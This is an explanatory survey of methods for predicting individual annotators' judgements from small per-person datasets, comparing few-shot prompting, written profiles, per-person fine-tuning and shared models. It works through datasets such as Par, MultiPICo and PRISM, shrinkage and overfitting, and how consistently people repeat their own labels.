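# Learning individual preferences from small per-person datasets: few-shot prompting, profiles and fine-tuning compared

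## What is being learned, and how little data is there for each person?

People often judge the same text differently. They may disagree about whether a reply is sarcastic or which of two story openings is better. Researchers try to teach a language model how one person judges, using labels that person has already given. They call this person an annotator or a rater, and usually have only tens or a few hundred labels from each. Even a set this small can serve as examples in the model's prompt, as material for a written profile of the person, or as data for fine-tuning the model.

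*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used four datasets in which annotators often disagreed. One of them, Par, contains 500 question pairs. The same four people scored every pair from −5 to 5 for how close the two questions come to being paraphrases. For the Quora questions "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", they gave scores of −1, −3, 5 and 4. In one of the competition's tasks, teams had to predict each annotator's score separately on pairs that their systems had never seen.

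The mean of the four alien scores is 1.25, but nobody gave a score within two points of it. Two people lean each way, so there is no majority to use instead.

### Why a majority label is not enough

Most machine learning projects collect several labels for each item, keep the majority or the mean, and treat the remaining disagreement as noise. Only part of it is noise. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as a kind of measurement and separates the sources of variation in labels. Some items are hard for everyone. Some people interpret an item in their own way and would do so again. People also have general tendencies, such as strictness, that affect their labels across items, and anyone can make mistakes when tired. A model can learn a person's lasting interpretations and tendencies from their past labels, but it can't learn to predict the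 mistakes.

Chew and colleagues applied this to VariErr NLI, a natural language inference dataset in which four annotators judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They modelled how often a label departs from the consensus. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 0.74 between items, 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between labelling trials. An annotator one standard deviation above average therefore had about 1.35 times the usual odds of departing from the consensus, and an item one standard deviation above average had 2.1 times the usual odds, so the person matters on this task, but the item matters more. However, four people are few from which to estimate how much people differ, and sentence inference leaves less room for taste than most of the tasks below.

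The same four people are easier to tell apart when more of their annotations are available. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, found only moderate agreement between any two of them, with Cohen's kappa between 0.31 and 0.41 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). One annotator chose "neutral" most often, another "contradiction". Chen and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell which of the four had produced a given label and its written explanation. It was right about 57% of the time from a single annotation, against 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 annotations by the same person. Averaging would remove momentary slips, so what remains must be fairly stable. Some of it is surely prose style, because the classifier had the explanations as well as the labels.

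Readers hardly agree on literary taste. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had 60 people choose between short pieces of creative writing, with three people reading each set of pairs. Agreement within these trios (Fleiss' kappa, a version of the same measure for more than two people) averaged 0.14 and was slightly below zero in the trio that agreed least, so the majority vote of three such readers is a poor guide to any one reader's preferences.

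Modelling individuals is also convenient because, as Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, the same model can give the group's spread of opinion if it is used to predict each member's answer and the answers are counted. The reverse isn't possible, since knowing that half of a group calls a joke offensive isn't enough to identify which members do.

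### The table of people by items

The data form a table with one row for each person and one column for each item. The cell in row *i* and column *j* holds the label that person *i* gave to item *j*. If person *i* did not label item *j*, the cell is empty, and predicting that judgement means filling it in. A person's labels make up their annotator row, which is incomplete if they skipped some items.

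The fill rate is the share of cells that hold a label:

fill rate = filled cells ÷ (people × items)

In the training portion of Par, four people each scored the same 400 question pairs, so all 1,600 person-item cells are full, a fill rate of 100%. MultiPICo is a collection of short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit that people marked as ironic or not. Its training portion has 506 people and 12,017 items, or about 6.1 million cells, but only 60,471 labels. The fill rate is 1%, because on average five of the 506 people labelled each item.

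A table can be sparse because a person gave few labels, which leaves little to learn from in that row, or because few items have labels from several people, which makes people hard to compare. A method that learns from one person's row alone is limited only by the first problem, while a method that looks for people with similar judgements may also need overlap. Sorensen and colleagues, discussing their own choice of approach, note that modelling each individual doesn't require people to have labelled the same items, whereas grouping people by how similarly they label requires a good deal of overlap.

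The datasets that recur in this field differ on both counts.

| Dataset | What people judge | People | Labels per person | Filled cells ÷ all cells | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Par | how far two questions are paraphrases (−5 to 5) | 4 | 400 | 1,600 ÷ (4 × 400) | 100% |
| VariErr NLI | whether a statement follows from a text | 4 | about 361 | 1,443 ÷ (4 × 388) | 93% |
| DICES-350 | safety of a chatbot conversation | 104 | about 350 | 36,050 ÷ (104 × 350) | 99% |
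| LiteraryTaste | which of two short texts is better | 60 | 100 pairs | 6,000 ÷ (60 × 2,000) | 5% |
| MultiPICo | irony (yes or no) | 506 | about 120 | 60,471 ÷ (506 × 12,017) | 1% |
| CSC | sarcasm (1 to 6) | 872 | about 29 | 25,574 ÷ (872 × 5,628) | 0.5% |
| PRISM | answers from chatbots | about 1,400 | about 6 conversations | 8,011 ÷ (1,400 × 8,011) | 0.07% |

The figures for Par, VariErr NLI, MultiPICo and CSC (the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus) cover only the training portions, while the other rows cover whole datasets. The training counts come from *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025), which describes the winning entry to the competition.

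Leonardelli and colleagues list 1,933 annotations on 500 items for VariErr NLI, but this is the number of label–explanation pairs, not the number of filled cells out of a possible 2,000. *VariErr NLI* (2024), the paper that introduced the data, explains that annotators could give an item more than one label, each with its own explanation. Sorensen and Choi's total of 1,505 ratings for the training portion probably has the same flaw, since it would average 376 per person and their own table puts the busiest annotator at 373. Their per-person average of 360.8 out of 388 items, or 93%, is safer. The gaps presumably come from items on which an annotator answered only "I don't know".

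Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 raters for DICES-350 and dropped 19 for careless work. They report in *DICES Dataset* that the remaining 104 each rated all 350 conversations, so the dataset should have 36,400 rows, one for each rater's ratings of each conversation. The copy that Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) used to train their models in *Beyond Demographics* has 36,050 rows. It is short by 350, the number of rows each rater should have.

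The amount of data per person in PRISM depends on whether a "label" means one scored answer or one conversation. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,500 people in many countries, who were each asked to hold six conversations with chatbots. Participants scored up to four competing answers to their opening message and two more at every later turn. That adds up to 68,371 scored answers, or nearly 50 per person, but each person's scores come from only about six conversations, and answers within a conversation share a topic. Because participants wrote their own prompts, hardly any answer was scored by more than one person, and a table of people by answers would have only about one in 1,400 cells filled. Community Alignment, a newer preference dataset that *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses alongside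 PRISM, has 15,000 participants in five countries, but adding participants does not increase the data for each person.

A single fill rate also doesn't show which evaluators rated the same items. CSC is the clearest case. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, had 60 people write replies to 32 imagined situations and gave each writer's replies to six evaluators. A second round had 128 writers, 40 situations and four evaluators per writer. The table of ratings therefore consists of 188 small, completely filled blocks, with no ratings outside them. Each evaluator shares every item with the three or five others in the same block and none with the remaining 866 or more.

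MultiPICo's annotators labelled only texts in their native language, so most of its empty cells were never meant to be filled. *MultiPICo* (Casola, Frenda and colleagues, 2024) gives counts for each language, which work out to a fill rate of 25% within Hindi and 4% within Spanish. The Spanish rate is close to LiteraryTaste's 5%, but the overlap between people is different. A LiteraryTaste reader has 100 pairs in common with two other people and none with the other 57. A Spanish annotator labelled about 197 of 4,683 texts and, if the assignment was random, would share about eight texts with each of 121 others. Eight shared yes-or-no answers are very little evidence of whether two people have the same sense of irony. The same calculation gives about 49 shared texts for two Hindi annotators.

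### Ratings and preference pairs

The labels in these tables are either ratings or preference pairs. A rating assigns a number or category to one item, as in Par or DICES-350. A preference pair records which of two texts the person chose, as in LiteraryTaste.

Ratings carry more detail than pairwise choices, and researchers can turn ratings into pairs but cannot recover ratings from pairs. Four answers with four different scores yield six pairs, though these are not independent, since someone who ranks A over B and B over C also ranks A over C. The drawback of ratings is that people use scales differently. In the alien example, one annotator gave 5 and another gave 4, but they may well have held the same opinion. Kirk and colleagues, who chose a sliding scale for PRISM, acknowledge that its scores are harder to compare between people than choices would be, and that the more demanding task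 adds some noise to each person's own scores.

To learn from pairs, researchers train a reward model, which gives every text a score *r* such that preferred texts score higher. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two texts have equal rewards, the probability is 0.5. If A leads by 1 it is 0.73, by 2 it is 0.88, and by 3 it is 0.95. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices likely, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. A pair the model ranks correctly by a margin of 2 adds 0.13 to this loss, and a pair it ranks wrongly by the same margin adds 2.13. Chung and colleagues fit one such model for each reader.

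The formula uses only the difference between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes no probability, so pairs alone cannot show whether a reward of 3 on one prompt means more than a reward of 2 on another. To handle this, *PerSPL* (2026), a method that supplements scarce labels by having the model label further answers itself, centres the scores within each pair before predicting which single answers a given user would like.

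The formula also shows what goes wrong when everybody shares one reward. Suppose three readers compare A and B, two of them always choose A, and the third always chooses B. A shared model does best by setting the reward difference between A and B at 0.69, which gives A a probability of two thirds. That matches the group's choices overall but not those of any single reader, because each reader always chooses the same text. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes differing preferences collapsing into a generic reward, and *PEBS* (2026) describes a fit to an average rater who corresponds to no actual annotator. The remedy is to let the reward depend on the person as well as the text, but then the model has to get information about the person from somewhere.

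### Four ways to use a person's labels

If the alien pair were new, annotator 1's earlier answers in Par could help a method predict the score. Sorensen and Choi reproduce one of these answers, about two questions on what new employees should know before their first day. The questions are identical except that one names the company Exact Sciences and the other names Garmin. Annotator 1 scored the pair −1, explaining that the companies are different. The alien questions are also nearly identical, except that one mentions a craft and the other an alien, and annotator 1 did in fact score them −1 as well. A good method should be able to pick up this sort of regularity.

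The simplest method is few-shot prompting, which shows the model the annotator's old answers as in-context examples. The prompt contains the Exact Sciences pair with its score, more of the annotator's scored pairs, and finally the alien pair with its score left blank. The model's weights don't change.

Profile conditioning gives the model a description of the person, either instead of the examples or alongside them. A language model can write this description by summarizing the annotator's past answers. An invented summary for annotator 1 might be "Treats questions as different once they name different things, but stays near zero if the rest matches." Sorensen and colleagues call such a summary a value profile. A profile can also come from a survey, or from age, gender and education alone.

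Per-person fine-tuning changes the weights. Chen and colleagues train a separate LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen base model, for each annotator. They train each adapter only on that annotator's labels, so Par requires four adapters. The prompt no longer has to contain the annotator's old answers, because the adapter has already learned what it could from them.

A shared model trains on everyone's labels at once and takes some signal of who is judging. For Par it would learn from all 1,600 training labels instead of 400. The signal can be very plain: Orlikowski and colleagues write an identification number in front of the text. It can also be something that the model learns. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, give each user a learned vector that goes in front of the prompt, and build all the vectors from one common stock of components, so that only the mixing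 weights belong to the individual. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) does much the same with rewards. It learns a handful of reward functions V₁ to V_K for the whole population, and gives annotator *n* the reward

r_n(A) = w_n1 V₁(A) + … + w_nK V_K(A)

where the weights of each annotator are never negative and sum to 1. It fits both the functions and the weights to pairwise choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. With such a design a new person costs only K numbers, which even a short row may be enough to estimate. The natural yardstick for any shared model is a content-only baseline, a model that trains on the same labels without being told who gave them. If the two score alike, the signal about the person has added nothing.

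The first three approaches use one row of the table, and a shared model uses all of them. In practice, the approaches can overlap. Sorensen and Choi fine-tune a single model on rows from all the annotators, then also include the person's own examples in the prompt for every prediction. Their prompts hold at most 3,000 tokens (word fragments), which leaves room for about 35 of an annotator's 400 Par labels, while a separate adapter can train on all 400. Two methods tested on the same annotator may therefore have very different label budgets, meaning the number of that person's labels each method is allowed to use.

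## How much can a few hundred labels reveal about one person?

Whether 35 labels in a prompt or 400 in a training set are enough depends on what there is to learn about the person. Some people call texts offensive more often than others do, regardless of topic. This tendency is a single number, the person's rate of saying "offensive", and a few dozen labels are enough to estimate it roughly. Taste that depends on content is harder to learn. Someone may object to jokes about religion, not mind jokes about politics, and forgive either if the pun is good. Describing such a taste takes a separate number for each feature of a text that matters to the person, and a model has to estimate all of them from the same few labels.

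### Estimating a general leaning

Individual annotators can lean strongly toward particular labels. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), one annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Chen and colleagues report that one of Par's four annotators gave low scores 59.2% of the time and another gave high scores 79.2% of the time, although all four scored the same question pairs.

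Suppose that in the long run a person would call a share *p* of all texts offensive. In a sample of *n* labels, the observed share varies around *p* with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error is largest when *p* is 0.5, at about 11 percentage points for 20 labels, 5 for 100 and 2.5 for 400. If a person's true rate is 60% in a population that averages 50%, the 10-point difference is smaller than the standard error with 20 labels, so it could easily be chance. The difference is two standard errors with 100 labels and four with 400. The stigma annotator, at least 37 points above the others, would probably stand out after 20 labels.

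The population average offers a second guess at the person's rate. Call this average μ, and let τ be the standard deviation of people's true rates around it. A weighted average combines the two guesses:

estimate = w × (the person's observed rate) + (1 − w) × μ

If *s* is the standard error of the observed rate, the expected squared error of this estimate is

w²s² + (1 − w)²τ²

because the observed rate misses the truth with variance s², μ misses it with variance τ², and the two errors are uncorrelated. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best weight:

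w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Shrinkage pulls a person's estimate towards the population mean. If true rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 10 points and lie near 50%, the weight on the person's own n labels is n ÷ (n + 25), so the population mean counts for as much as 25 extra labels.

| Labels from the person | Standard error of the observed rate | Weight on the observed rate | Typical error after shrinkage |
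|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 points | 0.44 | 7.5 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 0.80 | 4.5 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 0.94 | 2.4 points |

Guessing the population mean for everybody has a typical error of 10 points in this example. With 20 labels, a person's own observed rate is a slightly less accurate estimate than the population mean, and combining the two is more accurate than either. Someone who called 14 of 20 texts offensive gets a combined estimate of 59% instead of the observed 70%, while someone who called 280 of 400 offensive gets 69%.

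Pooling is useful because a method that sees only one person's labels cannot estimate μ or τ, which have to come from other people's labels. The spread of observed rates overstates the real differences between people, so estimating τ requires subtracting the sampling variance first. If everyone gave 20 labels and the true rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, the observed rates would have a standard deviation of 15. By 400 labels per person, pooling has almost no benefit, at least for estimating a leaning.

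Adding labels from one day makes an estimate more precise, but the estimate will still be wrong for another day if the person's leaning changes. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two people labelled examples in two batches on different days. One of them marked 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with no trend within either batch.

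Knowing exactly how often a person calls texts offensive doesn't help much in predicting their label for a particular text. If they do so 60% of the time, guessing "offensive" every time is right 60% of the time, and doing better requires using the text itself.

### Learning a taste

Logistic regression puts leaning and taste into one formula. It describes each text by *d* numbers, x₁ to x_d, called features. These might be the text's length or whether it mentions religion. The probability that the person labels the text offensive is then

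P(offensive) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d)

where σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The intercept *b* holds the leaning and the weights *w* hold the taste. Preference pairs depend only on differences between scores, so a dataset such as LiteraryTaste has no general leaning to find and the labels have to pay for taste alone.

A small sample can reveal a preference that depends on one obvious feature. In *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) noticed that one annotator of moral language tended to apply the label "Authority" whenever a text mentioned an authority figure, while the others used it more sparingly. They put 45 texts with this annotator's labels into a prompt and compared the results with those from prompts with randomly assigned labels. All six language models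 predicted "Authority" better with the real labels. For GPT-4o mini, the F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms, rose from 0.23 to 0.40. For "Equality", where the researchers had seen no clear pattern, two of the six models got worse. They concede that the annotator's frequent use of "Authority" may account for some of the gain, in which case the models had partly learned a general tendency to use that label.

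The number of labels needed grows quickly as models become more detailed. *Coupled Confusion Correction* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses confusion matrices, which record how often a person chooses each label for items of each true class. With ten classes, a matrix has 90 free numbers, and 100 labels provide only about ten for each class. Zhang and colleagues show that learning each annotator's matrix from that annotator's labels alone gives poor matrices for people with few labels. They found that many annotators in two image datasets make similar errors, so they cluster annotators with similar matrices and correct each cluster together. This method also pools data across people, but it pulls each person's estimates towards those of similar people instead of towards everyone's. However, their images have true classes, and similar errors in labelling images needn't mean that people also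 fall into clusters of taste.

Text embeddings raise the number of features much further. An embedding is a list of numbers, often thousands, that a language model uses to represent a text. With 3,000 embedding features, the model fitted to a person's labels has 3,000 weights to set. To fit 100 labels perfectly, the weights must meet only 100 conditions, giving a positive total for each text the person called offensive and a negative total for each of the others. Unless some text's embedding is a weighted sum of the others, the weights can be set to fit any pattern of labels, even a random one. Perfect accuracy on the 100 training labels is therefore no evidence that the model has learned anything about the person.

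If a model's weights classify every training example correctly, doubling them all makes every fitted probability more extreme and lowers the training loss. Unless something limits the weights, training keeps increasing them indefinitely, and the model makes confident predictions about new texts too. Many different sets of weights fit the training labels perfectly but disagree about new texts, so which set the model ends up with depends on details of the training procedure.

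Overfitting becomes a problem well before the features outnumber the labels. A linear classifier with 50 adjustable weights can perfectly separate 100 texts with coin-toss labels about half the time. In ordinary linear regression with normally distributed features, estimating the weights adds d ÷ (n − d − 1) times the noise variance to the expected squared error on new items, where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels. With 100 labels, 12 features add 14% of the noise variance, 50 add 102%, and 90 add ten times the noise variance. Logistic regression doesn't follow this formula exactly, but it gets worse in much the same way.

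The usual restraint is L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

(λ ÷ 2) × (w₁² + … + w_d²)

A larger weight now has to improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty, so a feature with little evidence behind it keeps a weight near zero, which is also a form of shrinkage. If the penalty instead applies to the distance from the population's weights, the model assumes that a person with no labels has average taste, and each label can move the estimate away from that average.

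In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared chatbot answers written with and without access to memories of their own lives. The researchers described each pair by 12 features, such as how relevant the memories were to the question, and fitted an L2-regularised logistic regression to the 291 pairs on which people had a strong preference. It predicted 72.8% of the choices of people who were not in its training data. But the model uses the same 12 weights for everyone, and about three pairs per person would be far too few to fit 12 weights to each. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* reduces the data needed from each person in another way, by fitting only a handful of weights per person.

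A separate LoRA adapter for each person is feasible, even though it has far more weights than any annotator has labels, because the base model can already read the texts and do the task to some extent. The number of weights matters less than how far, and in which directions, training can move them. Chen and colleagues make five passes over each person's 250 to 300 annotations with a low learning rate, so the adapted model stays fairly close to the base model, much as it would if training penalized large changes to the weights.

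### Recognising a person is easier than predicting one

Chen and colleagues could identify each of the four VariErr NLI annotators with 96% accuracy from 50 annotations, but this does not mean that 50 labels reveal nearly everything about a person. They trained their classifier on annotations of 250 items and tested it on annotations of 250 others. The classifier was right only 41.9% of the time when it was given a single annotation, with the sentence pair, label and explanation combined in one embedding. Such an embedding mostly reflects what the sentences are about, which is the same for all four people.

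They therefore reduced the item's content. Let E₀ be the embedding of the sentence pair and E₂ the embedding of the label and explanation, both scaled to length 1. They computed

E₂ − (E₂ · E₀) E₀

and rescaled the result to length 1. This removes the part of the annotation's embedding that points in the same direction as the item's. Accuracy on a single annotation rose to about 57%. On Par, where people's scoring habits differ more, the same method reached 87.8% from a single annotation and 100% from groups of ten.

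Writing habits such as length or the use of quotation marks don't account for all of this. After Chen and colleagues removed everything a linear model could predict from 20 such markers, a similar classifier still recognised 98% of VariErr groups of 20. The 96% for groups of 50 somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the researchers drew each person's 160 test groups from only about 230 annotations, so the groups overlap heavily. Choosing among four people is also much easier than choosing among MultiPICo's 506.

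More importantly, identifying a person from their labels can average over many answers, while predicting their next label concerns only one. If one person calls 40% of texts offensive and another 60%, with no further pattern in their judgements, the best guess from one label at who gave it is right 60% of the time. Checking whether more than half the labels are "offensive" identifies the person about 92% of the time from 50 labels and about 98% from 100. But someone who knows that the next label will come from the second person can still predict it correctly only 60% of the time. Averaging 50 labels divides their random variation by about seven (√50) and preserves the person's underlying tendency, but the next label has all its random variation.

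The classifier also receives the person's answers and explanations, whereas a model that predicts a label receives only the item. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an adapter for each person in VariErr NLI. With the better of two small base models, the adapters predicted the person's label correctly on 63.8% of new items. About 52% of all labels in the dataset are "neutral", so always answering "neutral" would have scored roughly 12 points lower.

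### How often people repeat their own answers

A model can't be expected to match a person's labels perfectly if the person wouldn't give the same labels again. The self-consistency ceiling is the rate at which people give the same answer when they judge an item a second time. Researchers rarely measure it. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 language-processing papers and found 56 relevant ones that reported this kind of agreement. Most of those measured it within a single session, when people may remember their earlier answers.

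In one study, 16 people labeled 50 items in each of four tasks and did so again two weeks later. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), 22 German–English bilinguals marked 96 texts as hateful or not, twice, at least two weeks apart.

| Task | Same person, second time | Two different people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
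| Hate speech | 74.5% | 64.2% | 10.3 points |
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% | 6.1 points |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% | 5.6 points |
| Entailment between sentences | 72.6% | 58.6% | 14.0 points |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% | 4.3 points |

People agree with themselves only slightly more than with each other. The difference roughly indicates how much identifying the annotator might improve a model's predictions. It is largest for entailment, even though that seems like one of the less personal tasks. However, the samples are small, and for every task except hate speech, the researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Easier items would raise agreement in both columns.

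Individuals can also differ widely from the average. In the hate-speech study, individual consistency ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. The person at 20.0% repeated only a fifth of their answers to a yes-or-no question, far fewer than expected by chance, and may well have mixed up the response options, whose order the researchers had shuffled.

People's strong preferences are more stable over time than their weak ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Consistency was somewhat higher in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, where one annotator kept 61 of 80 labels on hidden repeats and the other kept 67. On rating scales, how far a rating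 moves is more informative than whether it moves. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of model responses on five-point scales, and their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average when they saw a pair again in reversed order.

The memory-aware reward model's 72.8% accuracy is close to the 73.9% rate at which people repeated their own strong preferences. If that rate were the ceiling, the model would have almost nothing left to gain. But the 73.9% is 34 pairs out of 46, with a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 61% to 87%.

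Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) provide firmer evidence from a larger study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They predicted how 1,052 US adults answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Always guessing the sample's most common answer to each question was right 59.3% of the time. The last two columns below compare each method with these two figures.

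| What the prediction uses | Accuracy | Accuracy ÷ 79.5% | Share of the gap from 59.3% to 79.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| The person's demographics, in a prompt | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| The person's interview and survey answers, in a prompt | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same, with a model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |

Many papers divide scores by the ceiling, which gives 75% to a method that uses no information about anyone. The last column is more useful for judging personalisation because its baseline is what is possible without knowing the person. This difference matters when reading *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), which reports that simulations of individual survey respondents reached 87.7% of the human benchmark. That figure is their raw accuracy of 71.7% divided by the 81.72%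 retest accuracy that *Twin-2K-500* (2025) measured across 17 tasks. The accuracy measure gives partial credit for close numerical answers, so a middling guess could also score quite well.

"Ceiling" isn't quite the right word, either. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to show that a model can agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other, especially when annotators are noisy. The same holds for one person's agreement with themselves. Suppose a person gives their typical answer to a yes-or-no item with probability *q*, independently each time. They repeat themselves either by giving the typical answer twice or by giving the other answer twice, so their consistency is

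q² + (1 − q)²

With *q* at 0.85, this is 74.5%, the figure from the hate-speech study. But a model that always predicts the person's typical answer is right 85% of the time, because only the person's slips cause errors. The same 74.5% could also come from someone who is certain about 49% of the items and tosses a coin on the rest, in which case no model could beat 74.5%. If people's views stay the same between sessions, the limit on a model's accuracy lies between 74.5% and 85%. If some people changed their minds for good, their first answers may have been even more predictable.

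Slips make learning harder as well as testing. If a person departs from their typical answer 15% of the time, a weak preference appears in the labels at 70% of its true strength (0.85 − 0.15). Information depends on the square of that strength, so 100 of these labels carry about as much information as 49 from someone who never slips.

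## What do examples in the prompt and written profiles each contribute?

A few-shot prompt shows a model some of a person's labels exactly as the person gave them. A written profile can draw on hundreds of labels, far more than usually fit in a prompt, but it keeps only what its writer put into words.

### How a few-shot prompt works

Whoever builds the prompt must first decide which labels to include. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of choosing ten examples per annotator. Their team came second in the competition, which covered Par, VariErr NLI, MultiPICo and CSC.

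Similarity-based selection looks for past items that resemble the new one. The similarity *s* of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The procedure picks examples one at a time, always taking the candidate *x* with the highest value of

0.7 × s(new item, x) − 0.3 × (highest s between x and any example already chosen)

The subtraction keeps the prompt from filling up with nearly identical examples. For instance, a candidate with a similarity of 0.9 to the new item and 0.95 to an example already in the prompt scores 0.35. A candidate with similarities of 0.7 and 0.2 ranks higher, with a score of 0.43.

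Label-based selection ignores content and picks examples whose labels roughly match the person's usual proportions. If someone called 30% of texts ironic, about three of ten examples are texts they called ironic. This shows the model how often the person tends to use each label. Examples similar to the new item should reveal more about the person's taste, but all ten may happen to share one label, which would misrepresent how often the person uses it.

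Prompt layout varies little between studies. The prompt in *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), for example, begins with an instruction to copy one person's pattern of judgements and set aside the model's own preferences. It then defines the scale, lists the person's labelled examples, presents the new item, and asks for a number between two tags.

To produce that number, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If each permitted answer is a single token, a program can read off the model's raw scores *z* for those answers and rescale them to probabilities that sum to 1:

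P(answer a) = e^(z_a) ÷ (sum of e^(z_b) over all permitted answers b)

Ignatev's team used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable output. That is the right choice when only exact matches count, but another answer can be better when near misses earn partial credit. Suppose a model assigns 40% probability to a score of −1 on Par's scale, 30% to 3 and 30% to 4. If those probabilities are right, greedy decoding returns −1 and misses by 2.7 points on average, while answering 3 would miss by 1.9.

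The full set of probabilities also shows whether an answer was confident or nearly tied. Asking the model to rate its own confidence is a poor substitute. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with every prediction and discarded those below 80. This removed at most 0.32% of the predictions for any combination of criterion and field, although many of the remaining predictions agreed poorly with the experts.

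### Does it matter whose examples they are?

GPT-4o performed best of the three models that Ignatev and colleagues tried. Its errors appear below, as error rates for MultiPICo and VariErr NLI and as average distances, given as a share of the scale's range, for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Always the most frequent label | Ten similar examples | Ten examples in the person's label proportions |
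|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | 0.238 | 0.175 | 0.172 |
| MultiPICo | 0.316 | 0.294 | 0.300 |
| Par | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| VariErr NLI | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

How the examples were chosen hardly mattered. Par and VariErr NLI have only 50 test items each, so a difference of 0.01 on them means nothing. Adding the annotators' written explanations to the examples lowered GPT-4o's errors by another 0.01 to 0.02 on those two datasets, while Llama 3.1 70B, with label-based selection, did slightly worse on VariErr NLI. On MultiPICo, Llama and Claude Haiku 3.5 made more errors than the most-frequent-label baseline. Ignatev and colleagues attribute this to the models' weak support for some of the dataset's nine languages.

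The drop in error on Par, from 3.6 points to 1.3, doesn't show how much the model learned about each person, because GPT-4o can judge paraphrases without any examples and the comparison has no condition with an empty prompt or with somebody else's labels. Still, the model seems to have picked up personal habits. Par's third annotator gives a score of 0 much more often than the others do. The models reproduced this, and never predicted 0 for the first two annotators, who rarely use it.

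He and colleagues ran both of the missing comparisons. Their 32 trained annotators made 4,200 judgements of paired chatbot replies, half about which reply was more helpful and half about harmlessness. For each task, 21 people judged 100 pairs each, and they could prefer A, prefer B or stay neutral. Of each person's 100 judgements on a task, 40 formed a pool of possible examples and 60 were used for testing. The model answered in two rounds, first predicting whether the person would have a preference and then, if so, which reply they would prefer.

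Some prompts also included a log of the person's clicks and scrolling, or their spoken explanation of each example, recorded while they watched a replay of their session. Four kinds of example, four numbers of examples and four models made 64 combinations. The best combination, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and their explanations, raised accuracy on harmlessness from 48.2% without examples to 58.1%, the 9.9-point gain reported in the paper's abstract. The same combination raised accuracy on helpfulness by 5.8 points.

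The best of 64 results tends to overstate how well a method works. Averaged over all the combinations, examples raised accuracy from 45.2% to 48.0% on harmlessness and from 49.6% to 51.0% on helpfulness. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only three combinations did significantly better than the empty prompt on harmlessness, and none did on helpfulness.

In the paper's per-annotator results on harmlessness, two of the 21 annotators account for the entire average gain. One's average accuracy rose from 12% to 53% and the other's from 21% to 45%, while the remaining 19 gained nothing on balance. Without examples, the models answered "neutral" only 1% to 2% of the time on this task, while the annotators did so 44% of the time. A person whom such a model predicts correctly on only 12% of items must choose "neutral" nearly always, so a few examples are enough to correct the worst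 of the model's error. Examples could also reduce accuracy for someone the models already predicted well, as they did for one annotator, whose accuracy fell from 63% to 52%.

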